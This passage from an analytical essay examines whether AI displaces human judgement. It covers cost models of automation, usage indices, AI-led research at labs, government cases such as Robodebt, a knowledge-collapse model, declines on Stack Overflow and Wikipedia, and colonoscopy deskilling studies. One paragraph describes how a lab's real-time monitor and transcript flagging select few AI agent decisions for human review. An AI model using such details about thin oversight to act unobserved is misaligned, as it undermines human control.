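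Liability does less to protect people's jobs as AI improves. If the AI's error rate fell from 5 to 3.5 in 100, its total cost under high liability would be £177, less than the lone adjuster's £180, even though it would still make more mistakes than she does. Its error rate would have to fall below 2.2 in 100 for it to cost less than the adjuster and AI working together. Once AI makes no more errors than any arrangement involving people, raising the cost of errors can no longer save the adjuster's job and might even hasten her departure. Only a penalty specific to automated decisions would still favour her.

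The model also implies that change can be abrupt. Because total cost is a simple sum, an organisation minimises it by giving the whole task to AI or people, whichever is cheaper, so a tiny change in cost can switch the entire task from one to the other. Banerjee and colleagues add that if AI keeps getting cheaper while people do not, a task that has gone to AI will not return to people. That result ignores the cost of switching. The model also treats each task as fixed, so it cannot show whether firms would create new work for people. It describes what a cost-minimising organisation would do and does not estimate what real organisations have done.

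Two omissions matter for the displacement argument. The insurer counts only the errors it has to pay for, so if wrongly refused customers do not complain, λ stays low however much they suffer. It also does not count any loss of human influence, because no customer or court makes it pay for that.

### The case for collaboration

Organisations can also lose money by replacing people too soon. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), MIT economist David Autor and senior Google executive James Manyika argue that a tool built to automate a whole job, but not good enough to do so, tends to interfere with the person who has to make up for its failures. They blame this for the disappointing results of CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays, which gave radiologists its conclusion but no way to tell when to trust it.

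Autor and Manyika's most striking example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in June 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged as designed, and the pilots had to fly by hand amid at least 19 warning and caution messages. They had little recent practice at flying by hand and stalled an otherwise working aircraft. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the heads-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. A pilot who uses one keeps flying the aircraft and stays in practice, so there is no sudden handover if the screen fails. Autor and Manyika say airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when they use automatic landing.

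The two argue for collaboration only where automation is still imperfect and human expertise remains necessary, at least as a safeguard. A car's automatic gearbox, for example, doesn't need the driver's collaboration. Their case gives organisations a selfish reason to choose augmentation, but that reason disappears for any task that AI learns to do reliably alone.

Organisations also do not always recognise when automation is premature. Autor and Manyika recall the "factory of the future" that General Motors opened in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1984, where robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and sprayed paint on one another. These mistakes were obvious, and easier to spot than poor judgement. The company was also losing money on the plant, but did not close it until 1992.

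### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on samples of Claude use, offers a broad record of how people divide work with AI. The index counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little input, or asks only for corrections to the result. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works through a task with Claude, learns from it, or has it check their own work.

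In the most recent overall split, from February 2026, augmentation accounted for 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, according to PPC Land. The share was 52% in November 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives 57% for January 2025. On these figures, chat users have not moved rapidly towards substitution.

Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic classed 77% of use as automation in September 2025. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, according to the index's March edition (Anthropic, 2026). The fall is hard to interpret because more of the traffic now came from Claude Code, an agent that writes software and splits a job into many small requests, which the index counts separately. In the same period, the share of requests for automated sales outreach and for automated trading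 and market monitoring at least doubled.

For its June edition, Anthropic (2026) measured how many decisions users left to Claude, on a scale from one to five. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, its tool for general office tasks. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the overall difference in autonomy arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task, and the rest because they brought different tasks. This suggests that product design affects how much judgement users keep, although people who want to delegate may also choose the product that makes it easy.

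Other findings support the case for augmentation. People who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to work through a task with it and less likely to delegate the whole task. Claude produced more per turn in work typical of well-paid occupations than in low-paid work, but users also took more turns, so more output from AI did not mean less involvement by the person.

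All these categories describe how people interact with Claude, which is only a rough guide to who makes the decision. Someone who has Claude translate a contract automates the translation but may still weigh the deal herself, while someone who discusses a job candidate with Claude for 13 rounds may adopt its opinion entirely.

### AI companies' own research

AI companies have unusually good access to AI, and their staff know how to use it, so they may show early what other organisations will do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's research and development that AI performs. At the level the company calls "AI-led", Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

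Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude evaluator rate them. The estimate therefore relies on an AI's ratings of AI work, and Anthropic's staff might have rated the same tasks differently.

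People supervise only a small part of this activity directly. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Employees also watch their own agents, but in the company-wide checks, software selects the cases that people review.

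Google DeepMind described a less dramatic change in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The gap between the two companies' figures may be smaller than it looks, because they measure different things, and a person can steer a code change within an AI-led project. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This is compatible with the October figure, because AI can speed up research considerably while people continue to direct it.

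Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that AI would probably not be ready to take over whole jobs for most of the next decade. Anthropic's figures fit their claim that people are still needed, but the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes their timetable look cautious for this kind of work.

Deciding which research is worth doing has proved harder for AI than carrying it out. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*), two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

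The November results show that general progress in AI had not closed the gap with people on this task. They do not establish that AI judgement had become worse, because with only 92 pairs, luck could easily move a score by five percentage points. The comparison is also limited because the test treats experts' opinions as correct, so a model that recognised merit the experts had missed would lose marks.

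### From doing the work to supervising it

Companies outside the AI industry are also moving staff into supervision. An MIT working group on generative AI and the future of work studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries and reported in April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, the group found that workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, but found no consistent change in the skills the work required.

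A supervisor who used to fill in forms all day may now exercise more judgement by dealing with the difficult exceptions. But one who used to assess cases may now exercise hardly any and just click "approve". In an August 2026 paper that EconoTimes also describes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that people may pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking for approval.

The interviews at 58 companies contain examples of both. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that some firms moved people to work that AI could not do well, including code review, judgement in sales and strategic decisions. Neely notes that another company had an agent check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job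 because the company had eliminated the position. Anthropic interviewed its own customers and chose them for variety, so these proportions may not hold for companies in general.

Payroll records are consistent with this evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The changes were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to augment it.

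In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, skilled workers can be more vulnerable because they cost more. This result comes from holding the AI's capability and everyone's risk fixed. In practice, experienced workers may make fewer costly mistakes, or do things that AI can't yet do.

Firms still appear to value human judgement, but they want it from fewer and more senior people. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement, while junior posts make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. This reduces the number of people whose refusal could stop a decision and leaves fewer posts in which beginners can learn to judge, though it does not yet displace human judgement as a whole.

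### Who could overrule the software in government?

Three cases from government give some idea of how people use their authority over software.

In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged and did not tell the other 35 councillors where it came from. They passed it unanimously without amendment, and the mayor signed it. Rosário revealed how he had written it only afterwards, according to an Associated Press report from that November. He had chosen the purpose himself, and the councillors may well have judged the measure on its merits. But they did not know that ChatGPT had written the details, so they had no particular reason to look harder at them.

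Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on, according to records that *New Scientist* obtained in 2025 under freedom of information law. Kyle could ignore any answer, and his department told the magazine that ChatGPT did not replace officials' advice. The records cannot show how much the answers influenced him. A minister who consults a chatbot as well as officials is using AI to augment his judgement. AI would become a substitute for human judgement if he stopped asking the officials, or if they started sending him a chatbot's answers as their own.

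Australia's Robodebt scheme did the most harm, although it used simple arithmetic and no modern AI. From 2015, the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what they had reported. Anyone who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have been overpaid. Staff used to investigate such discrepancies before the government demanded money. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years earlier.

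Several people had the power to object. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not establish that someone owed a debt. The department did not change the scheme or appeal the ruling, so the case did not get a more public hearing. The government conceded only in November 2019, when a recipient, Deanna Amato, took it to the Federal Court. In 2020 it agreed to repay about A$720 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice casting doubt on it.

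As for the substitution condition, errors cost the department very little for four years because the recipients bore the cost. Carney could overrule the software in the cases that reached him, but most recipients never appealed. The government did not count its errors until a court case that threatened the whole scheme forced it to.

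## Can better AI advice leave a society knowing less?

When an organisation replaces a person with AI, it considers only its own losses, even though other people also learn from that person's work. When a claims adjuster works out why a certain kind of roof keeps leaking, she settles a claim for her employer, and other adjusters who hear about it learn why those roofs leak. If AI settles the claim instead, the insurer loses nothing, but the other adjusters learn less.

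In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model mathematically what happens when a whole society makes this exchange. In their model, AI gives accurate advice and everyone uses it sensibly, yet people can eventually make worse decisions than they did before AI existed. If the model is right, it supports the displacement argument's premises that people lose some of their capacity to judge and that the loss is hard to reverse.

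### Two kinds of knowledge

A programmer whose software keeps crashing needs to understand both the programming language and the peculiarities of her own program. Knowledge of the language is general knowledge, useful to a whole community, while knowledge of her program is context-specific and matters only to her case. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the two as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. They also assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't understand the disease may be unable to treat the patient.

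If the programmer spends an afternoon tracking down the crash, she gains both kinds of knowledge, but she does it to fix the program. Her contribution to general knowledge is one among many thousands, so it benefits her negligibly, and she ignores that benefit when deciding how hard to work.

A programmer who can get AI advice on what is wrong with her program has less reason to spend an afternoon studying it. Taking the advice is sensible, since she gets a better result for less work. But general knowledge goes out of date as new software, diseases and financial products appear, so it needs a steady supply of the discoveries people make while studying their own problems. If everyone takes the advice, that supply shrinks. People who come later inherit less general knowledge, which makes studying their own cases less rewarding, so they put in even less effort.

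### The equations

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's errors. Each person estimates two things, the general state of the world and the facts of her own case, and her decision fully succeeds if both estimates fall within one unit of the truth. The probability that an estimate with precision τ falls within that range is G(τ), which is 0.68 for a precision of 1 and 0.95 for a precision of 4. The slope of G, g(τ), is how fast this probability rises with precision, and it shrinks as precision rises.

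A person's knowledge of her own case has precision

Y = 1/σ² + λI·e + τA

Here σ² is how much cases vary, so 1/σ² is the precision of a guess made with no effort and no AI. e is her effort, λI is how much each unit of effort reveals about her case, and τA is the precision of the AI's advice.

She works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

ΔX·G(X)·λI·g(Y) = e^(α−1)

X is the precision of general knowledge, and ΔX is the value to her of getting her own case right when she also has the general state right. The right-hand side is the burden of a little more effort, and α, which must be above 1, sets how steeply that burden rises. More precise advice raises Y, which lowers g(Y) and therefore effort. Less general knowledge lowers G(X), which also lowers effort.

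The next generation inherits general knowledge with precision

X' = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + λG·I·e))

The inner bracket adds people's discoveries to the existing stock of knowledge. λG is how much a unit of effort reveals about the general state, and I is aggregation capacity, the size of the community that pools its discoveries. (In λI, the I just means "individual".) Σ² is how much the world changes between generations, which makes old knowledge less accurate.

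### An illustration

The following numbers are invented. Let α = 2, σ² = 1, λI = 1, ΔX = 1, λG·I = 10 and Σ² = 0.59, and let general knowledge start at X = 1.

Without AI, each person puts in effort of about 0.144. Together they add 1.44 to the stock, just enough to offset what goes out of date, so X stays at 1. A person gets the general state right with probability 0.68 and her own case right with probability 0.72, so she makes a good decision with probability 0.49.

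Now AI arrives with a precision of 3. Effort falls to about 0.018, but the chance of getting one's own case right rises to 0.95. The first generation is clearly better off, because its chance of a good decision rises to 0.65. But it adds only 0.18 to the stock, and the next generation inherits X = 0.70. By the fifth generation the chance of a good decision is 0.48, slightly lower than before AI. It eventually settles at about 0.45, with X near 0.41. The effort people save is worth only about 0.01 on the same scale, so they are still worse off.

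| Precision of AI advice (τA) | Effort at first | Chance of a good decision at first | Long-run general knowledge (X) | Long-run chance of a good decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.144 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The less accurate AI leaves people better off in the long run than either no AI or the more accurate one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, under a condition on σ² that the example meets, long-run welfare falls once AI's precision passes some finite level. The level of precision that is best for long-run welfare can be above zero, so the model does not imply that AI advice is harmful in itself. The model also doesn't specify how long a generation lasts, so we can't use it to estimate how many years the decline would take.

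### When does general knowledge vanish?

In the illustration, general knowledge shrinks but stays above zero. Acemoglu and colleagues use "knowledge collapse" only for a state in which it falls to zero. A society already close to that state will reach it if α − 1 is below 1/4.

This condition concerns how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. A 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by 1/(α − 1) per cent, which is 1% in the illustration and more than 4% when α − 1 is below 1/4. The threshold is 1/4 because, when X is very small, the effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)), which exceeds 2 when α − 1 is below 1/4. If α is 1.2, that power is 2.5, so halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter of its former level but cuts the effort people make to less than a fifth, and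 the stock keeps falling.

A society with such responsive people can still sustain plenty of general knowledge if it starts with enough and AI is not too accurate. As AI becomes more accurate, the society needs to start with more knowledge. Once AI passes a critical level of accuracy, no starting amount is enough, and the level of knowledge the society can sustain may drop suddenly to zero.

This gives the displacement argument a reason why the loss might be hard to reverse. A temporary ban on AI advice would restore general knowledge if it is still above the threshold that applies even without AI, but not if it has fallen below it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose suppressing AI advice until knowledge recovers and then permanently capping its precision. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no developer has a reason to make its own product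 worse, and that governments would struggle to define accuracy, let alone verify a cap across borders.

They also point out that nobody has measured how responsive effort is, although the collapse result depends on it. Doctors, lawyers and engineers can be sued and have licences and reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise accept that compulsory medical training makes effort less responsive. Residents who read up on a council's housing plan have no licence to lose, but the model describes them imperfectly, because most gain little personally from such reading even without AI.

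Unresponsive effort does not fully protect general knowledge either. When α − 1 is above 1/4, society no longer gets stuck at zero general knowledge, but general knowledge still falls towards zero as AI's precision rises without limit.

### Why pooling helps

Acemoglu and colleagues find that a larger aggregation capacity always improves matters. If more people share what they learn, the same effort adds more to the common stock of knowledge. The larger stock then makes effort more rewarding, so people also work harder. In the illustration with the more accurate AI, doubling the size of the community would raise the long-run chance of a good decision from 0.45 to 0.53.

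The protection grows slowly, though. For very large communities, the AI precision a society can withstand rises only with the logarithm of the community's size, so each tenfold increase in size raises that limit by about the same amount.

AI might do some of the pooling itself. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an AI whose contribution to aggregation capacity grows exponentially with its precision, at a rate η. General knowledge still dwindles as AI improves if η is below 1/(2(α − 1)), which is 1/2 in the illustration. Their proof does not cover faster growth, and no one knows the real rate. Kallel and El Louadi suggest AI could also make each person's effort more useful to others, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. In the equations, this would raise λG.

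### When one AI system does the pooling

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from April, examines whether AI pools knowledge well. In its model, each person starts with one independent clue about an unknown quantity. People repeatedly revise their beliefs by averaging those of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. Ideally, they would agree on the simple average of all the clues. An AI system takes a weighted average of current beliefs, combines it with its own previous output and feeds the result back to everyone.

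The system learns from beliefs it has already influenced. Suppose a population has a majority and a minority, and people in each mostly listen to their own group. Even without AI, the population ends up giving too much weight to the majority's clues. An AI that follows current beliefs closely learns this distortion, passes it back to the population and then learns from it again.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues ask whether a designer could choose training weights that improve the final consensus for every degree of segregation within a range, however much each group relies on the AI. They find that a range of weights works if the system updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but that essentially none do if it updates faster.

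Overweighting the majority worsens learning at any level of segregation. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and both rely on the AI equally, the majority's fair share of the training weight is 67%. If its actual share exceeds 80%, people would learn better without the AI. Favouring the minority helps only when segregation is moderate.

The paper compares this single system with several specialised ones, each trained only on the group that has first-hand information about a topic. People always learn better with the specialised systems than with none. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because different groups are informed about different topics and no single set of weights suits them all.

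The test for the global system is demanding, and an AI that updates quickly could still help a particular society if its designers understood that society's structure. The model also favours the specialised systems by giving each one the right informants. But the result qualifies the claim that pooling always helps. In the February model, the pool contains only what people discovered themselves, whereas an AI that learns from views it has already influenced can count some discoveries many times. Tools that pool people's views therefore need to keep track of whose views they are.

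A related danger is "model collapse", in which AI models trained on the output of earlier versions lose diversity and accuracy. In the model of *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), the effect on welfare depends on how severe the collapse is and how strong an incentive people have to do the task without AI.

### What if AI makes the discoveries?

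As of late 2026, the February model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures that biologists everywhere can use. Mathematics has since supplied stronger examples. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). By the count in djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), people and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

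Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension about "synthetic data", information that AI generates without human learning. It adds a fixed amount, τsyn, to the stock in each generation:

X' = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + λG·I·e + τsyn))

General knowledge then can't fall to zero, because some always arrives even if people do nothing. But more precise advice still reduces human effort, which lowers the stock of general knowledge for any given τsyn. In the illustration with the more accurate AI, people would add 0.18 instead of 1.44, so τsyn would have to be about 1.26 to keep X at 1.

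The extension holds τsyn fixed while the advice improves. But an AI good enough to give much better advice may also discover much more, so general knowledge could grow even as people stop contributing to it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce real novelty mainly where something can check its output, as in games, searches for better algorithms and formal proofs. Mathematics is therefore the most favourable case. By contrast, a proof checker can't establish whether a bypass will ruin a town's shops, and finding out may take ten years and many conversations with shopkeepers.

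The model also assumes that advice is useless to people without general knowledge, which may not hold. An AI agent can trade shares for a client who doesn't understand markets. If AI supplies both kinds of knowledge, decisions could stay good while people know less and less, and the fall in the last column of the table would not happen. Acemoglu and colleagues would reply that AI itself draws on what people have discovered, but that reply weakens as AI discovers more. Such a society would avoid the model's bad outcome, but AI would still have displaced human judgement, because people could no longer tell when the AI was wrong.

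### Would everyone stop learning?

In the model, everyone is alike and chooses only how much effort to make. The humanities scholar Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people who preserve knowledge and pass it on. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, whose work links human longevity to grandmothers who provide for the young long after their own childbearing years. Older experts similarly teach, write textbooks and correct mistakes because they care about their successors or their reputation. They don't do this to solve a problem of their own, so AI advice gives them little reason to stop.

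Robbins notes that such experts would have the same mathematical effect as synthetic data. Even a few would add to the stock of knowledge in every generation, so it could no longer stay at zero. This is a good objection to the prediction of complete collapse, but a weaker one to the prediction of a large decline, since a few experts might sustain only a small stock. The supply of experts also depends on how many people learned a subject when they were young, so it will shrink if firms hire fewer juniors. Robbins proposes creating posts in fields such as medicine and law for senior practitioners, who would audit AI output and use the errors they find to improve standards.

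People may also go back to learning for themselves when an AI answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and co-authors of Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but as more people copy, fewer check whether what they copy still works, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. The paradox persisted when people could also copy from an AI system, but disappeared when they could override a failed answer by learning for themselves. Overriding an answer requires people to notice the failure and still be able to learn. The simulation also examined how relying on AI can erode that ability, which is a question for experiments on individuals.

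In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Fetzer thinks the model is too optimistic about incentives. Companies can sell predictions about a particular person, whereas hardly anyone pays for replication, verification or public reasoning. Financial markets also reward firms for making customers predictable, and people who plan carefully and control their impulses are harder to predict. If he is right, companies would profit from people's failure to learn and might encourage it. He offers this as an interpretation and does not test it. As a remedy, he proposes public institutions that reward people for checking claims, which would increase what the model calls aggregation capacity.

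### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, is the closest real counterpart to the model's common stock of knowledge. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied what happened there after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They compared weekly posts with those on four similar sites: the Russian version of Stack Overflow, the Chinese site Segmentfault and two mathematics forums. They expected less effect on these sites because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China and was then poor at mathematics.

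Posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites over the first six months, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. The researchers regard 25% as a lower bound, since some users of the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. After ChatGPT's release, they fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, which would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate. They were down to about 30,000 by May 2024, but by then AI was too widespread for researchers to tell how much of the later fall it caused by comparing the sites.

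Posts by people who had posted before fell at every level of experience, while posts by first-time users fell only slightly. The average quality of posts, as measured by votes, did not change. Activity fell more for widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had more training data. This fits the model, in which people cut their effort most where the advice is most accurate.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site for three years after the release. They had an AI system grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in topics that had been common before ChatGPT. These percentages are shares of a shrinking total, so they do not show whether the number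 of advanced questions rose. The loss of basic questions may matter less than its size suggests, because the site probably already had answers to many of them.

People's roles also changed after ChatGPT's release. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) separates people who mostly asked questions from those who mostly answered them. The answerers answered much less. The askers asked less and answered more, which suggests that some of the effort AI saved went into helping others, a possibility the model leaves out. But fewer askers were giving those answers. Of the 7,308 who had answered questions before the release, 4,506 stopped, and only 611 other askers began.

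Programmers may post less in public without knowing less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and internal company wikis. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues think the move away from public posts is itself a loss, because anyone could read an answer on Stack Overflow, whereas a conversation with ChatGPT adds to data that OpenAI controls. Programmers could therefore learn less from one another while an AI company kept learning from their problems.

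### Reddit and Wikipedia

Other websites show much less change. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities that AI could not easily replace. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release to the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The rise could be due to chance, but the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

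Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis on 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. Communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as one for simple explanations, had been shrinking for at least five years before ChatGPT's release, so the 18% of posts they lost afterward, at the same rate of decline, is not strong evidence of substitution. The researchers argue that existing trends like this could explain other published declines, including Stack Overflow's, since a comparison with other websites cannot rule out causes specific to one site. This is a reason to doubt the exact figure of 25%, but it does not explain why Stack Overflow's decline accelerated so sharply within months of the release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also obtained similar results when they allowed each site its own trend.

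AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human posts on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that the AI-written share rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding even the smallest fall that earlier research had reported for Reddit would have taken a difference of 5.1 points. The upper ends of most of their estimates slightly exceed that figure, so they cannot quite rule out a hidden fall. The simplest reading is that AI displaced public questions first in programming, where its answers were good early on and people wanted a solution more than company.

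The evidence that Wikipedia has lost readers is stronger than the evidence that it has lost contributors. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) examined twelve language editions and found a significant fall in page views only in Swedish. The number of edits changed significantly in some editions, but most of these were in languages of countries where ChatGPT was unavailable, which would be surprising if ChatGPT had caused the changes.

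*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, 2025) compared new articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the subject with articles that did not. Views and edits of the similar articles hardly changed once the researchers had accounted for other factors, while the dissimilar articles gained. The knowledge-collapse paper cites the study as evidence that people read and write less where ChatGPT is a good substitute, but the similar articles declined only relative to the dissimilar ones.

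Wikipedia has since begun to lose readers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with their German or French versions and finds that the English ones lost substantial search traffic, relative to the others, when Google introduced AI summaries above its search results. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier and attributed the fall to generative AI and search summaries, according to Pew Research Center. An article in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reports that visits fell 23% between 2022 and 2025. Its author doubts that AI is the main cause and blames a generation that scrolls through fragments instead of reading articles.

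Someone who reads a summary of an article may learn as much as someone who visits the page, so lost visits do not by themselves reduce what people know. They could reduce it later, because Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects on editing so far as muted, but cites estimates that AI writes a growing share of the text in new articles. A steady number of edits could therefore hide a fall in the human effort that the model depends on.

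## Do people who rely on AI judge less well for themselves?

In the knowledge-collapse model, people who rely on AI learn less, but they could still learn as well as before if they made the effort. The displacement argument's fourth premise adds that people lose some of their capacity to judge, a claim researchers can test on individuals. Someone who has used AI for months might perform worse without it. She might also accept its mistakes while using it, even if her skill is intact. An insurer that pays an adjuster to check AI decisions should worry about both.

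### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes them. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021. Once introduced, the software was active on some days and switched off on others. The study covered 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction and 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each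 had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study's main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were therefore busier and may have seen patients with fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took, so they could not check whether the doctors had started to hurry.

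Another of their results makes this explanation more plausible. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Otherwise, either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or something else had lowered detection for everyone. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards a loss of skill. They suggest that some trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

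*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections to the study. One is that two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds for the first measure, because the average fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is roughly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change, but they were so rare that the results are compatible with a change of almost half in either direction.

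Two later studies found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Fifty-three doctors performed them, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. The study was not randomised and covered a single centre. Improvement from three years of ordinary practice could also have hidden some loss of skill.

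*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compares how 13 Norwegian doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that is easier to record than adenoma detection but less established. Six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the less experienced group performed almost the same after AI as before it.

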